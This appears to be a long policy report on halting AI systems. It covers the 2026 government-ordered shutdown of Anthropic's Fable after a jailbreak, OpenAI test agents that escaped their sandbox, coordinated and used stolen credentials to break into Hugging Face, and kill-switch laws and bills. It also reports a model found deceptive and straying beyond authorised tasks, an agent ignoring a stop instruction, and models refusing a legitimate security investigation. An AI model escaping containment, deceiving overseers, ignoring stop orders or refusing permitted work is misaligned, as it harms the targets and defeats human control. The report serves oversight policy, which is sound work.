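An organisation choosing an agent may struggle to find out which of these protections it offers. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents, found that several acted autonomously with no documented way to stop them. These agents may have an undocumented stop, but a user whose agent has started deleting files has no time to search for it. On some business platforms, customers can only halt every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company running 40 agents would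 then have to interrupt 39 working agents to stop a faulty one, and a manager who is not yet sure of the fault may well wait.

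## Frontier models: who stopped what in June and July 2026

When a developer halts a misbehaving agent, the underlying model keeps serving other users. Two stops in the summer of 2026 involved some of the most capable models. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shut an intruder out of its systems without knowing it was a group of OpenAI's agents.

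### Friday 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. It released Fable to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them.

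Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the events of the next day, based on accounts from unnamed people on both sides. Officials spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they phoned the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that they did not describe. The models stayed up past that deadline.

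The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company removed access for everyone. Users lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

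The Commerce Department used a rule about foreigners to shut down Anthropic's models for Americans too, and Lutnick apparently intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The Department claimed the authority to stop the models, but Anthropic was the one able to cut off, within hours, customers who used them over the internet. It cannot do this with the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's own systems.

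### A narrow jailbreak and a novel use of export law

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that nobody had shown any resulting harm. It later tested other models on the same material. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

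Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but outside experts largely agreed with its assessment. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending software need to ask. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

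The government said that hostile actors might bypass the safeguards. An administration official added that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. This distinction is reasonable, since a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model can do more damage. But the demonstration elicited only abilities that weaker models already had. It showed that Fable's classifiers could miss a borderline request, as Anthropic had acknowledged at release, but not that anyone could access the dangerous abilities.

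In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon called on Thursday night and the letter arrived on Friday afternoon, so any evaluation prompted by Amazon's report must have taken less than a day. A source familiar with the government's thinking instead complained that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

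The legal basis was also weak. The Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation the letter cites concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreign nationals of every country. It is also unclear whether answering a prompt exports anything, because the user never receives the model's code or weights, the numbers it learned in training.

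The Department could reply that foreign laboratories can acquire some of Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because export rules do not generally treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as handing it over. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Kessler told the committee that this kind of letter did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. A single department could therefore withdraw a model worldwide without the checks required for one export application. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through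 private letters to individual companies.

### How the models came back

The government had not announced what evidence would persuade it to lift the order. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company at first wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

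Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the approved list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Department lifted its controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public could use it again from 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos to the rest of its partners, including those abroad.

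Perez thinks rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect staged returns like this one. This return let defenders back in before the general public and gave officials time to test the new safeguards. But its conditions came from negotiation, so another company could learn little from them about how to reopen its own model.

The fix also had a drawback, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That judgment makes an emergency shutdown of the earlier version harder to justify, though strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing.

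### What the stop did to customers

Anthropic's other models kept running, which gave customers something like a safe state. Cosmic, a company that sells software for managing websites, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it switched its Fable agents to Opus 4.8 as soon as the directive arrived and switched them back when access returned. It recommends running agents on a schedule, so that a failed run skips one cycle instead of bringing down the whole service. Cosmic sells such agents, but the advice is sound for work that can wait.

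Switching models is easy only if the older model can do the job. An agent that depends on Fable's extra ability may do worse work on Opus 4.8 without an obvious error, so the customer has to retest it. Organisations that used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems lost a tool that Anthropic describes as better at that work than any other model. Axios reports that the loss also hampered cyber defence in allied countries.

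In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to consider whether they needed their own checks on the nationality of AI users. Such checks would let American users keep their access during a future stop. But companies would have to collect sensitive information about people who only want to use a chatbot, and foreign employees would still lose access.

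Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption, although the government had ordered it. Kessler answered for the order in Congress more than a month later, after access had returned. Companies that had built products on Fable had no part in the dispute and no say in when it would end.

### Hugging Face stops an unknown intruder

No government gave an order in the July incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they left it and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find solutions to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

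| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service | It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–16 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder that had entered its systems between 11 and 13 July | It removed the intruder, then disclosed the attack on 16 July |
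| 17 July | OpenAI read about the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to agents acting inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigated |
| 20 July | The two companies found the same stolen credentials in their separate investigations | OpenAI stopped the tests and began containing the agents |

Hugging Face had the authority and the capacity to protect its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that AI software sorted the company's security alerts and found a pattern that indicated an attack. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They needed to know that the access was unauthorized, but not who the intruder was.

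Identifying the intruder was harder. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. When it disclosed the intrusion, it still did not know which model had carried it out.

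OpenAI connected the attack to the agents four days after that disclosure. Until then, Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems, but the agents were still running. The tests continued, and on 19 July agents were again gaining unauthorised control of systems inside OpenAI. A target can shut an agent out, but only someone who controls the machines the agent runs on can stop it from trying elsewhere.

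OpenAI could have halted the test three weeks earlier. Its staff had linked the suspicious activity to that test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but they had no clear trigger for stopping it. The agents were meant to work separately, and according to OpenAI's technical report, its incident-response leaders did not grasp in early July how significant the communication between them was. An independent investigation cited by Perez found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

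OpenAI had chosen to run the tests with reduced safeguards and was responsible for deciding in advance what would end them, but it had not defined which behaviour required a stop. The people on call were testing models meant to behave like attackers, so some alarming activity was normal, and it would be unfair to put most of the blame on them.

OpenAI took longer to halt the research model than to halt the test. It reported that it had shut down all work involving the model's family by 23 July, and that two days later it stopped all training and use of the model itself and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been receiving little traffic, which shows that even someone with full authority to stop a model inside one company has to find every copy first.

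### New rules for the next alarm

On 27 June the test kept running because staff were unsure. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if an alarm summons them and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and says it will specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

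The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, so a decision could take about an hour in all. At Hugging Face, about eleven and a half hours passed on 11 July between the agents' first access to confidential information and the first commands they ran on its machines. A decision within an hour would have been quick enough to prevent the later stages. It might be too slow against faster agents, and it is only possible if the monitoring detects them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it reached that conclusion knowing what had happened.

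OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. It is returning other models to use one task at a time, with tighter limits on their network access. As of its August report, it had not switched the original test back on. Hugging Face improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which seems to be a direct response to an intrusion that spread over a weekend. It also advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, so that a provider's safeguards cannot delay the investigation.

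### Six places to halt a running agent

OpenAI eventually had to stop tests, cancel accounts, cut network connections and lock away a model. Perez distinguishes six places where someone can halt an agent, which differ in who controls them and how much keeps running afterward.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider that trained it | The model refuses the task or obeys an instruction to stop | Commands already sent, and any agent that ignores the instruction |
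| Its links to tools | The deployer and the owners of the tools | The agent can no longer use that account or service | The agent itself, through any other access it has |
| The program's server | The deployer or its hosting company | The program sends no more commands | Jobs it has already started on other machines |
| The model's servers | The provider or a cloud company | Every agent that relies on those servers loses the model | Agents that can switch to another model, and copies hosted elsewhere |
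| The processors | The owner of the data centre | Everything running on those chips stops | Copies on other chips |
| The power supply | The data centre or the electricity company | Everything in the building stops once backup power is off | Copies in other buildings, and jobs running elsewhere |

The program in the third row ran the commands in the deleted-branches example. Summer Yue relied on the model when she told her email agent to stop, and it did not stop. Hugging Face acted on the links by cancelling credentials. Anthropic cut off access to the model at its servers, which left Cosmic's program free to switch to Opus 4.8. That helped an honest customer, but an agent that somebody wanted to stop could also keep running by switching models.

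*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a series of levels at which an AI agent can be stopped, from hardware to software and communications. Each level has one or more "owners" with technical control over it. The owner at a given level may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. According to the analysis, halting an agent at its processors or power supply does not depend on the agent's cooperation, but it also affects people unconnected to the incident, because many customers share a data centre.

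A halt at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A broader halt is likely to disrupt more unrelated work, so Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. Whoever gives the order needs to know where the incident is coming from, who controls the relevant switch, how to reach them and how to check that the halt worked.

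In July nobody knew all of this. Before 20 July, a government could have ordered OpenAI to halt its agents only if someone had worked out that they were OpenAI's. Cutting off whole networks or data centres as a precaution would have harmed many innocent users and might have missed the right machines. Being able to trace an agent quickly may therefore be as useful as having another way to stop it.

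In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall asked several specialists how such a switch might work. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation said that stopping a system locally can be as simple as unplugging a cable, but that doing so globally would be almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested chips that work only while they keep receiving a message from the authorities, perhaps every minute. An old railway rule similarly treated a missing signal as danger. But a broken connection could shut down a hospital's software as well as a dangerous agent, unless the hospital had a fallback.

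Vermeer also doubts that companies would use a switch if they had one, because stopping costs them money while their competitors carry on. Events in June and July offer some support for this. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable until it received a legal order, though it had good reason to think the jailbreak was minor, and OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue.

### Stops before release

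Holding back a new model avoids much of this disruption because no customer has built anything on it yet. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request and released it in July. According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest, and the government's only leverage came from voluntary agreements.

OpenAI stopped a later model on its own initiative. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI had the authority and the capacity to stop the release, and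 the evidence to justify it. Neither the Commerce Department nor Hugging Face had all three.

A company can keep running a model internally while its release is held back, so a check at release cannot prevent harm done during testing. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released, and agents using GPT-5.6 took part despite the government's review of that model.

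It also comes too early to help with a fault that appears only once millions of people are using a model. The laboratories have published less about how they would respond to such a fault. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers experiments and other internal work. After the June directive, Anthropic promised to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic did not set a threshold for withdrawing the model altogether.

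Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies in place "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Anthropic automatically sends it to Opus 4.8, so the company already has much of what it would need for a planned withdrawal. If it published the conditions under which it would send all of Fable's requests to Opus 4.8, customers could test their products on the older model before they needed it.

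## What the law requires: oversight, stopping and liability

In the two stops in the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls and Hugging Face used its own security staff. Neither relied on a law written for AI. A few jurisdictions have laws about stopping AI systems. The European Union's is the most detailed, but its main rules on human oversight do not apply until December 2027 or later.

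### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are part of products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, tell the deployer which measures to take, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and disregard it. They must also have a stop button, or some equivalent, that halts the system in a safe state, a term the Act does not define.

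The article adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have checked it separately. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police and border control if they consider the second check disproportionate. The waiver could cover cases like the Detroit arrest, where a second check might have mattered most.

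The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These are most of the conditions that Crootof and colleagues want met before anyone blames a reviewer. The list leaves out time, although "support" could reasonably include enough colleagues to share the work. A deployer that gave trained reviewers thirty seconds per case might still argue that it had complied.

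If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend its use and promptly tell the regulator and the provider or distributor. Perez points out that the provider writes those instructions and that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding the risk. For instance, a hospital might notice a sudden jump in recalls but would struggle to discover that the software had become slightly worse at finding one kind of tumour.

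Companies do not have to follow any of these rules yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules days before they were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as software that reads mammograms.

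### When the duty moves to another company

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else developed, and so take on the provider's duties. The company can put its own name on the system, modify it substantially, or change its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original developer then stops being the provider but still owes the new one information and reasonable technical access, mainly to help show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

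Suppose that in 2028 a software company runs a program that ranks job applicants. A recruitment agency sells the program under its own name, and a supermarket chain uses it. A manager at the supermarket notices that the program puts everyone who has taken parental leave at the bottom of the list.

| Company | What the Act requires | What the company can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket (deployer) | Suspend its own use, and tell the agency and the regulator | Its own use of the rankings |
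| Recruitment agency (now the provider) | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system | New sales, and perhaps its customers' accounts |
| Software company (no longer the provider) | Give the agency information and technical access | The program itself, for every customer |

The agency has the duty to fix or disable the program, but the software company controls the servers. The regulator can order the agency to act by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the agency's other customers use the program on 1,000 applicants a day, it could rank another 15,000 people before the deadline.

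The agency could avoid this with a contract clause requiring the software company to switch the program off within an hour of a request. The Act requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on technical help, but Perez notes that it has no rule on what they owe each other when the system has to stop. Official guidance might fill the gap. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the duties of companies along the supply chain and on what counts as a substantial modification.

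### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The European Commission can already act against general-purpose models, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT. *Article 93* allows it to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting promises binding.

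This power took effect on 2 August 2026, too late for either of the summer's incidents. It would have been much more useful in the dispute over Fable, which was on the market, than in OpenAI's runaway test, because the Commission could not have had a research model withdrawn that was never on the market.

The Act lets the deployer's staff stop a system and lets public authorities control whether a system or model stays on the market. Perez finds no authority that can order a running system into a safe state. The Act requires companies to notify one another and the regulator, but it does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped.

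### Korea's emergency shutdown and Vietnam's incident rule

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has included an emergency shutdown rule since 2020. The head of any central government agency can tell a developer, user or provider to shut a system down if this is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. The rule would not cover a scheme like Robodebt, though, because false debts do not usually pose an immediate physical danger.

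The science minister may publish and recommend minimum protection measures, including an emergency shutdown, but the Act does not require companies to adopt them. An agency could therefore order a company to use a shutdown mechanism that was never built. It is also unclear which agency should act, since they all have the same power. A newer Korean law, the Framework Act on AI, took effect in January 2026 and lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. That law mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

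Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, assigns duties more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help with the repair. State agencies can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the company to fail first. Perez considers this the most complete assignment of stopping duties in any national law surveyed.

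But Vietnam's rule applies only once a serious incident has occurred. The law has an earlier trigger, a finding by the authorities that a system risks causing serious harm, but it covers only systems that were already running when the law took effect, and only during a transition of 12 to 18 months. A system launched today could keep running until it caused a serious incident. Combining Korea's trigger with Vietnam's division of duties would make a better law than either country has.

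### Forty instruments, seven binding rules

Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven, all of them laws, contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it.

| Law | Who acts | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers and providers; regulators for market access | Mainly a suspected risk or a breach of the rules | The system in use, or its sale |
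| Korea, Intelligent Informatization | Any central agency | Imminent physical harm | The system |
| Korea, AI | The science minister | A breach of safety duties | The company's provision of the system |
| Vietnam, AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | The system, or its sale |
| China, generative AI (2023) | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a violation | The content, or the service |
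| China, human-like AI (2026) | Providers and regulators | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider | A licensee disables the label that marks content as AI-made | That licensee's use |

Even seven is a generous count, because the Californian law deals with missing labels. It gives the provider 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the system keeps running for everyone else. Only three of the laws address a system in operation: the EU's, Vietnam's and Korea's older one.

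The gaps are largest for agents. No law in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployment runs on, and none provides for a halt at several places at once. The laws also do not specify the order of shutdown, who may restart the system, or what evidence a restart requires. China's 2026 rules come closest to protecting the evidence, because they require a provider that stops a service over a security threat to keep the relevant records.

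American state laws focus on reporting. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the report must reach an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model. Twelve states have also passed laws requiring companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, though none requires the chatbot to end the conversation.

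The company policies mostly concern whether to develop or release a model. OpenAI, for example, promises to halt development at a critical level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not provide for stopping a model that customers are already using.

The survey leaves out laws that regulate an existing activity that now uses AI, such as driving, so it does not count California's power to ground robotaxis or the rules requiring trading firms to have kill functionality. AI is therefore easier to stop in practice than the figure of seven suggests, at least in industries that had strict regulators before AI arrived. The survey's finding is most worrying for general-purpose agents, which do not belong to any one industry.

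### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The most detailed American proposal is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Congress has not passed it.

The bill covers only large companies. To be covered, a company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or something that incorporates one. It must also offer the system to others through a hosted or similar service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

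Each company would have to be able to take four measures: stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of them after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event would qualify:

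1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

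The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would verify. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency rules. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the system.

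The bill fits the events of June and July poorly. In June nobody had shown that Fable caused harm, resisted shutdown or pursued a goal of its own, so the Secretary could probably not have used this law to order it offline. In July the agents did pursue unintended goals, but OpenAI was running a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the test stopped being structured when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. Congress should state in the bill whether the exclusion still applies after an escape, because the July incident was the sponsors' main example.

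The reporting deadline is also too long. A company would have 15 days to tell the department about a covered incident, whereas the July attack on Hugging Face escalated within half a day. The Secretary could act sooner only after hearing about the incident from someone else.

### Other American proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill (S. 5417), a House bill from Representative Kean, and an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom issued on 18 September 2026. The order is meant to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch.

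Two years earlier Newsom had vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training of a model, the model itself and every version under the developer's control, so the requirement would have fit a case like OpenAI's search for copies of its research model. The bill would also have required developers to state in advance when they would use the shutdown and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Unlike the federal bill, it would in some circumstances have extended the shutdown duty to companies that run large computing clusters.

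### The arguments over a government kill switch

Rep. Ted Lieu argued for the AI kill switch bill in August by saying that advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The idea of a kill switch has support in both parties. When an interviewer asked President Trump in April whether AI needed one, he replied that "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and endorses the House bill (*FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

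A second argument should appeal to people who distrust the government. Washington has already shown that it can take a model offline. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. A statute could limit that power by requiring a defined incident, a proportionate response and a route to court, but only if officials had to use it instead of export controls. The House bill does not require this.

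Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals leave unclear who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. This is partly unfair to the House bill, which names an official and four triggers. But the fourth trigger is very broad. Its examples include a system that disobeys an instruction in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define. An agent that deleted a company's financial records against orders might qualify, although switching off the model for every customer would be absurd. The proportionality requirement should prevent that, but it relies on the Secretary's judgement.

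The power could also be misused. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* argues that it becomes a political or commercial weapon if too few people hold it, and is useless in an emergency if too many do. This fear of misuse is realistic, since a federal judge found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism. The House bill's safeguards are weak, because an order could last indefinitely and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. Perez proposes that every order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary, and specify what would allow the system to restart. These changes would not delay the first order, so there is little reason to leave them out.

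TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes the risk to companies that depend on a model the government might suddenly halt. The bill would partly address this by requiring the department, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Narrow switches are also technically possible. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that blocks the credentials of a single agent, session or request, or in an emergency those of a whole company account.

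A narrow switch is less useful when nobody knows where an agent is running. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a single measure may be enough to block one malicious customer, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broad measures coordinated across companies. The House bill would apply only to the company that operates the model, so it could not compel the cloud company or the data centre, which might be the only ones able to stop an escaped copy.

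The switch could become a target. A group of lawyers and technologists argues in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that a mandatory switch would expose critical infrastructure to new risks, and that regulation should focus on testing, secure design and resilience. An attacker who could forge a shutdown order might disable thousands of businesses at once. But Anthropic switched off Fable within hours without such a law, so providers of hosted models already have controls that an attacker could target. The bill would mostly add a new person who can give the order, and companies would need to verify that an order came from the Secretary. Perez adds that this check should be independent of the agent, which should not be able to judge the order or disable the switch.

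The security objection applies much more strongly to switches built into hardware, such as chips that need regular authorisation to keep running. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a version of such chips in 2024. A successful attack on the licensing system could stop every chip that needed renewal. Testing and resilience would reduce the need for any kind of switch, but they cannot halt an agent that has already passed its tests and escaped.

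### Britain's position

Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. The remark in the title continues "created in the US", and the practical problem is that Britain could switch off every advanced system on its own soil and still face the effects of models running in American data centres.

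On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

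A government can consistently doubt the value of a national switch and want an international agreement. But to be useful in an emergency, the compact would have to go beyond a principle of human control and establish which government can ask for a halt, which company must carry it out and how quickly. If Britain waits for the principles before it legislates, it will have no answers of its own to those questions in the meantime.

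### Liability that follows control

When nobody stops a system, who pays for the harm is a separate question from who could have stopped it. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive settles part of that question for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

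Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence is reasonable for a ladder, which the manufacturer may never see again, but not for software that it changes every month. The new Directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, if the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or approves changes to the product, or can supply updates, directly or through another company.

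Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower in 2027 that stops when it detects a child. In 2028 an update makes the mower worse at detecting children at dusk, and the mower injures a child. The company cannot defend itself by showing that the mower was safe when it left the factory. The same would apply if the company had left the software unchanged when the mower needed an update to stay safe. If the company had supplied that update and the owner had not installed it, the company would have a good defence, but this defence would rarely be available to a company that installs updates automatically.

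The Directive is less clear about companies that can disable their products remotely. Its definition of control refers to changes and updates but does not mention remote shutdown. A company that can send a shutdown command can usually send an update too, so it will normally remain in control. The Directive does not create a separate duty to disable a product. But a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any recall or other safety intervention. An injured child's lawyer could argue that people expect a company to switch off a mower it knows to be dangerous. That argument seems sound, but courts have not yet tested it.

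The Washington appeals court took a similar view of Anthropic. It gave weight to the company's power over future versions of Claude, even though Anthropic could not switch off the Pentagon's copies. In Europe, a manufacturer may also remain responsible for a product it cannot stop, as long as it can supply updates.

The Directive also avoids some of the problems Article 25 causes. The company that sells a product under its own name and the company that developed it both count as manufacturers, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. In the recruitment example, rebranding moved the duty to act away from the company with the servers. If the product had instead been something like a lawnmower and had injured someone, both companies would have been liable.

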